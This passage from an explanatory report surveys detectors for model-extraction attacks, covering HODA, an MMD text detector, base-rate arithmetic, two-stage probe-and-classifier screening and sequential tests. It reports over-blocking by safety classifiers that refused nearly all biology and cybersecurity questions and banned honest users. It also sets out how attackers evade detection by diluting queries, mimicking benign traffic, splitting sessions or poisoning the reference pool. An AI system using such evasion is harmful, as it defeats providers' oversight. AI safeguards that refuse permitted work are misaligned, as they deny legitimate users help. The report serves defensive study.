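VarDetect also had trouble detecting attackers who mixed malicious queries with benign ones. On clothing, with the threshold at 0.25, it caught attackers whose queries were 15% malicious but missed those whose queries were 5% malicious. Pal and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the autoencoder and alters each image to bring its code closer to (0, …, 0). This evasion failed at every step size. However, the update rule in their paper adds the gradient of the distance to that point, which would move the code further away. If the experiment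 used this rule as printed, the failure is weak evidence that VarDetect resists such attackers.

HODA measures the hardness of each query using copies of the protected classifier that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues save during training, for example after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 passes through the data. Each new query goes through all five copies. Its hardness is the number of the first copy, counting from 0, after which the label never changes. If the copies output "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog", the hardness is 1. If they output "bird, deer, bird, frog, deer", it is 4. The service can compute hardness for any query because the calculation doesn't use the true label.

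Most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Images from elsewhere seldom are, because the classifier learned nothing in particular about them and its early guesses keep changing. HODA therefore records how many of a user's queries fall at each level of hardness and compares these shares with the typical ones:

distance = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between the two lists of shares. Suppose that typical shares are 70%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% from easiest to hardest, and that an attacker's are 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15%. The correlation is 0.83 and the distance 0.17. The threshold for 100 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.044, so HODA would flag this invented attacker. To set the threshold, the researchers drew 40,000 random sequences of benign images and took the largest distance among them.

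Using 11 saved copies instead of five, HODA caught all the simulated attackers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after 100 queries, including Knockoff attackers, and wrongly flagged 0.02% of benign users. It did as well on Caltech against attackers who sent ImageNet photographs, on which the single-query detectors had failed. HODA's signal, hardness, differs from the one Atli and colleagues used, but much of the improvement must come from judging a hundred queries together.

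The low false positive rate depends on what the simulated users sent. On CIFAR-10, all 10,000 users drew at random from the same 6,000 test images, so each had nearly the same mix of easy and hard pictures. A real customer might send only blurred pictures of frogs. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested users who sent images from another dataset with matching categories, and described HODA's performance in that test as "decent".

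Attackers can dilute their queries here too. When 90% of an attacker's queries were benign images, HODA still caught most attacks given a long enough history. The exception was Knockoff Nets against the CIFAR-10 classifier, which it did not reliably catch even after 4,000 queries. At that level of dilution, an attacker has to send ten queries to get one useful answer.

### Maximum mean discrepancy for text

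Most of these signals disappear with language models, because attackers don't shift pixels by equal steps and often take their queries from Wikipedia or public sets of exam questions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) also compare a whole collection of queries with typical use, but they do it for text. They put every query through an existing public sentence encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a vector (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They train nothing themselves.

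The detector then takes a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account, several accounts or the service's whole traffic, and asks whether its embeddings are spread like those of past benign queries. MMD answers this with a function k that gives the similarity of two embeddings u and v:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 when u and v are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. The researchers start from the typical distance between benign queries and average the results for half, one, two and four times that width. For a benign collection X and a window Y,

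MMD²(X, Y) = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

MMD² is the average similarity between two different benign queries, plus the average similarity between two different queries in the window, minus twice the average similarity between a benign query and one from the window. If the benign queries and the window come from the same source, the three averages differ only by chance and the result is close to zero. Suppose two benign queries have an average similarity of 0.60, two attacking queries 0.70, and one of each 0.50. A window containing only attacking queries then has an MMD² of 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.30.

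The threshold comes from benign traffic alone:

1. The defender sets aside 80% of the benign queries as a reference pool and keeps the other 20% for testing.
2. From the pool, the defender draws two random collections of 1,500 queries and computes the MMD² between them. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the value gets by chance.
3. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these 1,000 values.
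4. For each incoming window, the detector computes the MMD² against 20 random collections from the pool and averages the results. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

A 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5% of benign windows, but the detector flagged only 0.3%, probably because of the averaging in step 4. Averaging reduces the random variation that comes from the choice of reference collection, whereas each value used to set the threshold comes from a single comparison. When Liu, Guo and Dong used one reference collection per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%, and with five it was 0.3%. Scoring a window against all 20 collections takes about a third of a second.

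### What the text detector catches

The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and benign traffic built from four published attacks. In one pair, the attacker asks a chatbot medical questions that a program generated to cover the subject, while benign users ask their own medical questions. In another, the attacker puts questions from a reading-comprehension test into a fixed template. In the other twelve, the attacker sends text derived from Wikipedia, some of it scrambled into random words, to models built for tasks such as judging film reviews, spotting hate speech or answering yes-or-no questions.

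The researchers also adapted six older methods to the same embeddings, windows and benign-only calibration. The table shows four of them. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of the benign queries, adjusted for their spread in each direction. DATE is a network trained on benign text to spot replaced words, and it scores other text by how unfamiliar it looks. Both methods score single queries, so the researchers averaged the scores over each window.

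| Method | Benign windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack share | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD performed clearly better overall. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with a 5% attack share, but it also flagged one benign window in seven. On five of the pairs, lowering MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at the 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 1.6%.

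The averages hide large differences between the pairs. At a 5% attack share, MMD caught every window of template questions but only 4% of the windows that mixed Wikipedia-derived text with reading-comprehension or yes-or-no questions. Both of those benchmarks are built on Wikipedia passages, so the attacking and benign texts have much in common. Even at a 10% share, MMD caught only 61% and 51% of these windows, respectively.

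A flagged window doesn't show who sent the attack queries. If attack queries make up 10% of a 1,500-query window, honest users sent the other 1,350, and the score doesn't show which 150 to refuse. If each window holds only one account's queries, the service at least knows which account to cut off.

### Why the older methods fail on text

The six older methods had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers had rebuilt them around windows and text embeddings. In a separate test, the researchers kept each method as close as possible to its original design. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users' streams and 49.0% of attackers', so it was slightly more likely to refuse an honest user than an attacker. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attacking ones. Distances between text embeddings evidently don't follow the bell curve that PRADA uses to recognize honest users, and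 queries drawn from Wikipedia don't form the near-identical pairs that SEAT counts.

Scoring one query at a time, DATE reached an AUROC of 49.5 and Mahalanobis distance reached 70.1. AUROC is another name for AUC, given here on a scale from 0 to 100 where guessing scores 50, so DATE did no better than guessing.

Even so, DATE flagged 99.3% of the windows that contained only attacking queries. The adapted version raises the alarm when a window's average score is unusually high or unusually low. With an alarm for high scores only, DATE caught 64.3% of these windows, the rate it would get by catching all of them in nine of the fourteen pairs and none in the other five. In those five pairs, the attacker's text presumably looked more normal than the honest users' text. If so, scores above and below the benign average would cancel out in an AUROC averaged over all the pairs, but a two-sided test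 on windows can use both.

The same change raised SEAT's average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, though its false positive rate rose from 7% to 13%. SEAT's original rule flags users who send too many similar queries. An attacker who takes queries from across Wikipedia may well send fewer similar queries than customers who all submit film reviews.

### Diluted attacks and window size

A little algebra explains why detection falls off so steeply at low attack shares. Let ρ be the share of attacking queries in the window. Putting the mixture into the formula for MMD² gives, on average,

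MMD²(mixed window) = ρ² × MMD²(pure attack window)

With the similarities invented above, a window made up entirely of attack queries scores 0.30, one with 10% attack queries scores 0.003, and one with 5% scores 0.00075. Halving the share of attack queries cuts the score to a quarter. Chance variation in MMD² falls roughly in inverse proportion to the window's size, so if an attacker halves the share, the defender needs windows about four times as long.

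The window-size test fits this pattern. On the same five pairs, Liu, Guo and Dong varied the window from 100 to 1,500 queries:

| Window | Flagged at 5% attack share | Flagged at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 74.4% | 93.6% |

The false positive rate stayed at or below 1.2% throughout. When at least half of the queries in a window were attacks, detection rates were near 100% even with windows of 100 queries. A short window is therefore enough for an account that sends only extraction queries. The defender needs a longer one when the attacker mixes in cover queries, or when pooling many accounts in case several are working together.

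The choice of encoder matters less. Across five public encoders, the false positive rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%, and the detection rate at a 5% share ranged from 52% to 72%.

### Attackers who choose their queries with the detector in mind

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested attackers who know about the detector. They used MeaeQ, an attack that selects useful sentences from Wikipedia text, against a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One variant penalised selections that would raise the MMD, and another picked sentences close to the benign ones.

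| Attack | Flagged at 5% attack share | Flagged at 10% or more | Accuracy of the substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| With a penalty on MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Close to benign sentences | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

Trying to evade detection lost the attacker around a third of the substitute's advantage over guessing, which would be right about half the time on this task, and the detector still caught the attacker in most windows. But both variants could only choose among existing sentences. An attacker could instead have a language model rewrite useful queries in the style of ordinary customers. This would take little effort, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test it. The experiment covers one attack on one task, so evasion may not always reduce the substitute's accuracy this much.

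### When the reference traffic contains attacks

The detector takes for granted that the reference pool is benign. A provider usually fills such a pool from its own logs, and an extraction campaign may already be in them. The researchers tested this by adding attacking queries to the pool and recomputing the threshold:

| Attacking queries in the pool | Benign windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack share | Flagged at 10% |
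|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The figures look erratic, but the formula for mixed windows accounts for them. When the pool contains attacks too, the signal depends on the difference between the two shares:

MMD² = (share in window − share in pool)² × MMD²(pure attack window)

The detector flagged almost no windows whose share of attacking queries matched the pool's, because a matching window gives it no signal. In the table's four cases where the shares differed by five percentage points, it flagged between 57% and 63% of windows. It makes no difference whether the window contains more attacking queries than the pool or fewer. When 10% of the pool's queries were attacks, the detector therefore flagged 94% of entirely benign windows and passed almost all windows that were also 10%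 attacks.

If an attacker extracts slowly and steadily, their queries could become part of what the detector treats as normal, especially if the provider keeps refreshing the reference pool with recent traffic. But if the provider froze the pool, new but honest uses would look suspicious as customers' habits changed. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend starting with traffic the provider has reason to trust and controlling what enters the pool afterwards.

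## How many honest users will be refused by mistake?

Honest users far outnumber attackers on most services, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. That gives 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

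### Why most alarms can be false

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are right:

share = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Here b is the base rate (the share of sessions that are attacks), TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. In the example, b is 0.0001 and the share of alarms that are correct is 0.087. If 1% of sessions were attacks, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but it would still refuse about 990 honest sessions. A higher base rate makes an alarm more trustworthy but barely changes the number of honest users refused, which depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

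The share of a detector's alarms that are genuine depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Missing some intrusions changes this share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces it from 66% to 58%.

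Axelsson was mainly concerned about the security officer who has to read the alarms. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most would have lost all trust in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. A service that refuses automatically has no such officer, so its false alarms block honest customers instead.

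### Moving the threshold

An operator who finds 1,000 wrongful refusals too many can raise the threshold τ, but will then miss more attacks. The table continues the example under the assumption that the scores of benign sessions and those of attacking sessions follow bell curves of equal width.

| False positive rate | Honest sessions refused | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Alarms that are right |
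|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 85 | 15 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 68 | 32 | 87% |

Each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate spares fewer honest sessions for every additional attack it lets through. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% spares about 9,000 honest sessions and lets through four more attacks. Lowering it from 0.01% to 0.001% spares 90 honest sessions and lets through 16 or 17 more attacks.

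Where to stop depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrongful refusal costs c and a missed attack costs m, the service does best to refuse whenever

P(attack | score) > c / (c + m)

If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the service should refuse any session with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack, and nearly everyone it refuses will be honest.

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It deliberately set them to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, and made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. It expected many false positives among biologists, whose blocked questions went to a less capable model, and accepted them because it believed misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The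 next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide margin for cybersecurity. A margin this wide would be harder to justify against extraction, because one session of harvested answers seldom does catastrophic damage.

### Errors per query and per user

A false positive rate means little without its unit. If a single-query detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign queries and its errors are independent, a user who sends n queries has this chance of at least one wrongful refusal:

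1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest queries, and its errors are independent, an honest user who sends 10 queries has a 1% chance of being flagged at least once. For a user who sends 1,000 queries, the chance is 63%. To keep that user's risk at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only 1 honest query in 100,000.

False-alarm rates are hard to compare because researchers report them in different units. Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per run of 50 queries, while SEAT's rate was per account. The MMD detector for text flagged 0.3% of benign windows of 1,500 queries. A business that sends 150,000 queries fills 100 windows. If the errors were independent, it would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

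Companies' figures need the same care. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a chat session may be little more than one request, while an AI agent's session can run for hours and include hundreds of calls. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session with 500 requests has a 39% chance of at least one.

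### Why the same users are refused repeatedly

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a detector usually errs for a reason that persists, such as a user's camera, profession or way of working. Suppose 1,000 honest users send 1,000 queries each and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 queries. If the errors were independent, about 632 users would be refused at least once and only about four would be refused five or more times. If the same 1,000 errors all fell on ten users, the other 990 would have no queries refused, while the ten would have a tenth of theirs refused and would probably leave.

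An average score can hide frequent refusals in particular subjects, as tests of Fable 5 show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, includes results from Vals AI, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Vals AI scored the model twice, first with a weaker model answering the refused questions and then with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Vals AI also reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

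The share of affected tasks varied just as widely between test collections. It was about 8% on Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful work, mostly in science, and about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks for AI agents. Anthropic's wide safety margin explains some of this. The classifiers were meant to detect dangerous subjects rather than extraction, but a detector of probing queries could produce the same pattern because it also reacts to unusual subjects and habits.

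### What an error-free test can prove

A detector that wrongly flags a share p of benign inputs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no mistake on n independent ones. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that an error-free test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The digit detector that Hanzlik and colleagues built flagged none of the 500 benign test images, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. In the example with 1,000,000 sessions, that rate would mean about 6,000 wrongful refusals. Showing that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign samples without an error. For at least half of the alarms in the example to be right, with 95% of attacks caught, the rate must be below about 0.0095%. Showing that takes about 31,500 benign sessions without an error.

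The n in this formula has to count independent units. PRADA raised no false alarms on 180,000 benign queries to a digit classifier, but the queries came from only 30 simulated clients. For estimating the share of customers whose habits would set off the alarm, n is 30, and the result is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. VarDetect flagged neither of its two honest users, which is compatible with a rate of up to 78%.

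Simulating more users doesn't necessarily help if they all draw from the same small set of images, as HODA's 10,000 do. The formula covers only sampling error, and it assumes that the test inputs were drawn at random from the traffic the detector will receive. Testing on clean digits, however many, can't show how a detector will treat crumpled receipts. PRADA raised no false alarms on digits but flagged about half of honest users' streams when researchers tried it on text.

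### Honest users who look like attackers

Developers who run benchmarks are probably the hardest honest users to tell apart from attackers. Their scripts put thousands of exam questions on unrelated subjects into a fixed template and record every answer, as an attacker would to collect training data. Daily News' *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses*, an unsigned summary of social media posts, describes a user who lost an account after running an evaluation harness, the software that automates such tests. An Anthropic representative reportedly said the company doesn't ban people for this and attributed the ban to a false positive by an automated account classifier. The summary gives no further evidence.

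Security researchers take products apart to see how they work, and a detector may not recognize their purpose. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media, describes people who used AI coding tools to study their own gadgets. Some users of OpenAI's Codex, including one who had been examining Samsung smart TVs, received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming.

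Heavy automated users stand out by volume alone. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* is a blog post by a customer who paid €220 a month and left Anthropic's coding tool running in the background while doing other things. During one of these sessions, the service returned the error "this organization has been disabled". The post's title is the blogger's guess at the cause, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed.

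Customers with unusual data are the last group at risk of being refused by mistake. Examples are the simulated car that set off PRADA's alarm and the honest VarDetect user whose pictures came from unfamiliar categories.

A ban can also affect people who sent nothing suspicious. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a business customer complains that its whole team lost access, and wonders whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites were the cause. The customer's separate API account kept working and was still billed, but the administrators could no longer see the bills because the ban covered their email addresses. Anthropic says networks that resell access to its models mix extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so banning one of their accounts may block both.

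These complaints show that automated enforcement can go wrong in all of these situations, but they don't show how often it does or whether an extraction detector was ever responsible. People who lose an account also have a reason to omit facts that might justify the ban.

### Screening in two stages

A service can screen queries with a detector that needs little compute, then check the flagged ones with a more accurate detector before refusing anyone. Suppose that, in the opening example, all 1,095 flagged sessions go to a second detector, which confirms 95% of the attacks and clears 95% of the honest sessions. That leaves 90 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 64% of the refusals are correct instead of 9%, but the service misses five more attacks.

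Anthropic uses such a system against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works:

1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's own internal activations, scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe costs almost nothing.
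2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model, trained as a classifier, reads the exchange.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high.

The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them (a "shadow" deployment). The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second look, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, down from 0.38% for the original system. The paper's figure includes all flagged queries, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be slightly lower if any of them were real attacks.

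The second stage can't take all the credit for that fall, however. Cunningham and colleagues also compared several versions of the system:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
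| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The single classifier in the second row refused slightly fewer queries than the final system. The second stage mainly saved computing power, because a lightweight detector could screen every query without the system refusing everyone it flagged.

Two stages help most when they make different mistakes, because the second can then clear honest users whom the first flagged. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which may be why combining the probe with an external classifier worked well. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so scientists' requests probably go to the second stage disproportionately often.

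Google's researchers describe a variant with two thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a more expensive language model classifies those in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which raises the cost.

This approach is harder to apply to extraction. Dangerous content is visible in the exchange, but a maths problem sent to extract the model looks like any other, so the second stage would need evidence from outside the exchange, such as the account's earlier queries.

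### Suspicion that builds up over a session

Waiting for more evidence is an old idea in intrusion detection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting before responding to a signal. It argues that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, apply a running score to language models. With the settings they use for a budget of 500 queries, the score of a session's nth query is

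s = 0.20 + 0.15·L + 0.15·K + min(0.35, 0.0014·n)

L is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if it contains a term such as "define", "explain" or "which". The last term grows with every query until it reaches 0.35. Once the score exceeds a threshold, the service keeps answering but adds a sentence about an obsolete or marginal topic, meant to make an attacker waste queries on it. An honest user flagged by mistake therefore gets an answer with an irrelevant remark added, rather than a refusal.

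The researchers simulated 500 benign sessions of 50 medical queries each:

| Threshold | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 0% |

The zero follows from the formula, since no query in a 50-query session can score above 0.57. In a longer session, an honest user who keeps working will eventually set off the alarm. From about the 72nd query, any long question that contains "explain" scores above 0.6, and from about the 179th, any question of eight tokens or more does.

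Dai and Dong also simulated four kinds of heavy user, including a student who asks 100 quick questions before an exam, and report no false alarms for any of them. These results are hard to rely on because other results in the paper contradict its scoring formula. The detector reportedly recognised attackers by their fifth query at a threshold of 0.6, but under the formula a score can't reach 0.6 until about the 72nd query. The attackers' average score was 0.86, although the formula's maximum is 0.85. The detector used in the experiments must have differed from the published one.

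Resetting the suspicion score with each session protects regular customers but also makes it easier for attackers to avoid refusal. When Dai and Dong's attacker, who was already disguising the queries, split 500 of them into 20 sessions, the defence lowered the copy's agreement with the original by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 5.6 in a single session. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion over the whole account, but with this formula every regular customer would eventually cross the threshold unless old queries gradually stopped counting.

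### Review and appeal

Human reviewers can correct some of the remaining mistakes, but review is slow. If each alarm takes ten minutes, the 1,095 alarms in the opening example take about 180 hours, most of them spent on honest users. Many services therefore act on an alarm before reviewing it and let users appeal.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans of all kinds, not only for extraction. Between July and December 2025, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of appeals and about 0.1% of all bans. The true share of wrongful bans could be higher, because some honest users don't appeal and reviewers sometimes uphold a mistake. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones were overturned, there would be about 47,000 wrongful bans in total. The actual number is probably lower, since a spammer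 with a hundred accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest customer with one.

Users also cannot appeal a restriction they don't know about. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which said that users would see when safeguards against distillation took effect, but not when safeguards against building competing models did. After protests, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the latter. It apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

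A penalty limited to one service does less harm when the detector is wrong. In November 2026, a developer lost an entire Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems, unrelated to AI use. The company added that misuse of Antigravity or its Gemini models disables only that service, and only after a warning. An honest user flagged under that policy would keep their email, and the warning would give them a chance to object before losing the service.

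## Is the alarm early enough, and what should the service do when it sounds?

A detector can catch every attacker and still fail to protect the model if each alarm comes after the attacker has collected enough answers to extract it. The detection delay is the number of queries the service answers before the alarm. Whether a delay is short enough depends on how many answers the attack needs, which can range from one to millions.

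### How many answers an attack needs

Learning a model's design takes the fewest queries. Oh and colleagues needed only one crafted image to detect a max-pooling layer. With ordinary images, their accuracy at predicting twelve design choices levelled off at about 500 queries, so an alarm after that point would do very little to protect the design.

The number of queries needed to copy an image classifier depends mainly on which images the attacker has. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.6% accurate. An attacker with images of the right kind used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, to make a 91.7% accurate copy with 8,000 queries. Knockoff Nets needed 30,000 queries to reach 87.8%, and an attack that generated all its images needed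 20 million to reach about the same accuracy. Newer attacks need fewer queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports 75% accuracy after about 2 million, and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports 81.6% after only 5,000.

Copying a skill from a language model can require fewer answers than copying an image classifier. *s1* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that became competitive with OpenAI's o1-preview after training on 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. The researchers chose the 1,000 questions carefully, so they may have collected more answers than they used. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on 3,000 question–answer pairs raised a very small model's score on school-level maths by 10.4 percentage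 points.

The last column of the table assumes a delay of 1,500 queries, the window that Liu, Guo and Dong used in their text detector.

| Goal | Answers used | Result | Share collected before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a max-pooling layer, crafted image | 1 | 94.8% correct | all |
| Infer twelve design choices, ordinary images | 100 | 73.4% correct | all |
| Copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 91.7% accurate | 19% |
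| Copy it with Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 87.8% accurate | 5% |
| Copy it with generated images | 20,000,000 | 87.2% accurate | under 0.01% |
| Distil reasoning (s1) | 1,000 | competitive with o1-preview | all |
| Distil school-level maths | 3,000 | +10.4 points | 50% |

The same delay that stops a Knockoff attacker near the start would let someone repeat the s1 experiment in full.

Stopping an attack partway doesn't undo it, either. The Knockoff copy was 64.0% accurate with 9,000 answers instead of 30,000. Guessing gives 10%, so the first 9,000 answers produced more than two-thirds of the full attack's improvement over guessing.

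Providers tend to measure detection delay in hours, which doesn't show how many answers an attacker has collected. Khilar quotes one provider as saying that it often bans distillation accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. An account that sends ten queries a minute collects 1,200 answers in that time, and a hundred such accounts collect 120,000. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which simulates traffic to a language-model service, assumes that the provider takes far longer to identify a distillation session, with a median of about 90 days. Its reason for assuming a long delay is plausible. The accounts send ordinary cover traffic at first, and their later queries overlap with those of heavy honest users.

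### How fast the best possible detector could be

A sequential test checks the evidence after every query and stops as soon as it has enough, so it can flag an obvious attacker sooner than a detector that always waits for 100 queries. The standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945, requires the probability q(x) that an attacker's query produces an observation x, and the probability p(x) that an honest user's query does. The detector multiplies the ratios q(x)/p(x) as the queries arrive and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/a. The chance that an honest user ever triggers the alarm is at most a, however many queries the user sends.

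Taking logarithms turns the product into a running total, with the alarm at ln(1/a). Each attacking query adds, on average,

D = sum over x of q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far attack traffic differs from benign traffic. The average number of attacking queries before the alarm is therefore about

ln(1/a) / D

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that no test can have a lower average if it keeps false alarms at or below *a* and is certain to catch the attacker eventually. Wald's test approaches this limit as *a* gets smaller.

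Suppose the service accepts a false alarm for 1% of honest users, so a = 0.01 and ln(1/a) = 4.6. Atli and colleagues' detector for the Caltech classifier flagged 63% of attacking photographs and 44% of benign ones. A flag then adds ln(0.63/0.44) = 0.359 to the total, and a photograph without a flag adds ln(0.37/0.56) = −0.414. For an attacker, the average is

D = 0.63 × 0.359 − 0.37 × 0.414 = 0.073

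and the alarm takes about 4.6/0.073 = 63 queries. That would be early enough against a Knockoff attack and slightly too early for an attacker who needs 100 images to infer the model's design. On the bird classifier, where the detector flagged 93% of attacking photographs and 7% of benign ones, D is 2.2 and the first two photographs are usually enough.

A much stricter limit on false alarms adds only a modest delay. Lowering the false-alarm rate from one honest user in 100 to one in 10,000 doubles ln(1/a) to 9.2, so the Caltech detector would need about 126 queries instead of 63. Most services should accept that delay because honest users vastly outnumber attackers.

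Making the attack subtler delays the alarm much more. If only 10% of the Caltech attacker's queries are probing and the rest look benign, D falls to about 0.0007 and the alarm takes about 6,300 queries, 630 of them probing. The attacker has to send many extra queries, but gets ten times as many useful answers before the alarm.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, derives what the most careful attacker could do. That attacker sends real users' prompts and merely picks useful ones more often than real users would. If c is the share of useful prompts in the campaign and p their share in benign traffic, each query contributes

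D = c · ln(c/p) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

In the chat logs that Khilar used, p was 1.48%. With a = 0.01, an ideal test would need about 42 queries to catch a campaign with 10% useful prompts, but about 5,500 to catch one with 2%. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries each, an attacker avoiding the alarm could send only about 51 more useful prompts than the 291 expected from ordinary users. Imitating honest traffic therefore makes extraction very slow, and it only delays the alarm as long as some difference from that traffic remains.

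Real detectors do worse than these figures. The formula assumes that queries are independent and that the defender knows both distributions. Khilar's calculation also assumes that the defender knows which accounts to watch. The limit on false alarms holds only for honest users whose queries follow p, so the test could still flag an honest customer with unusual photographs.

### Refusing queries and suspending accounts

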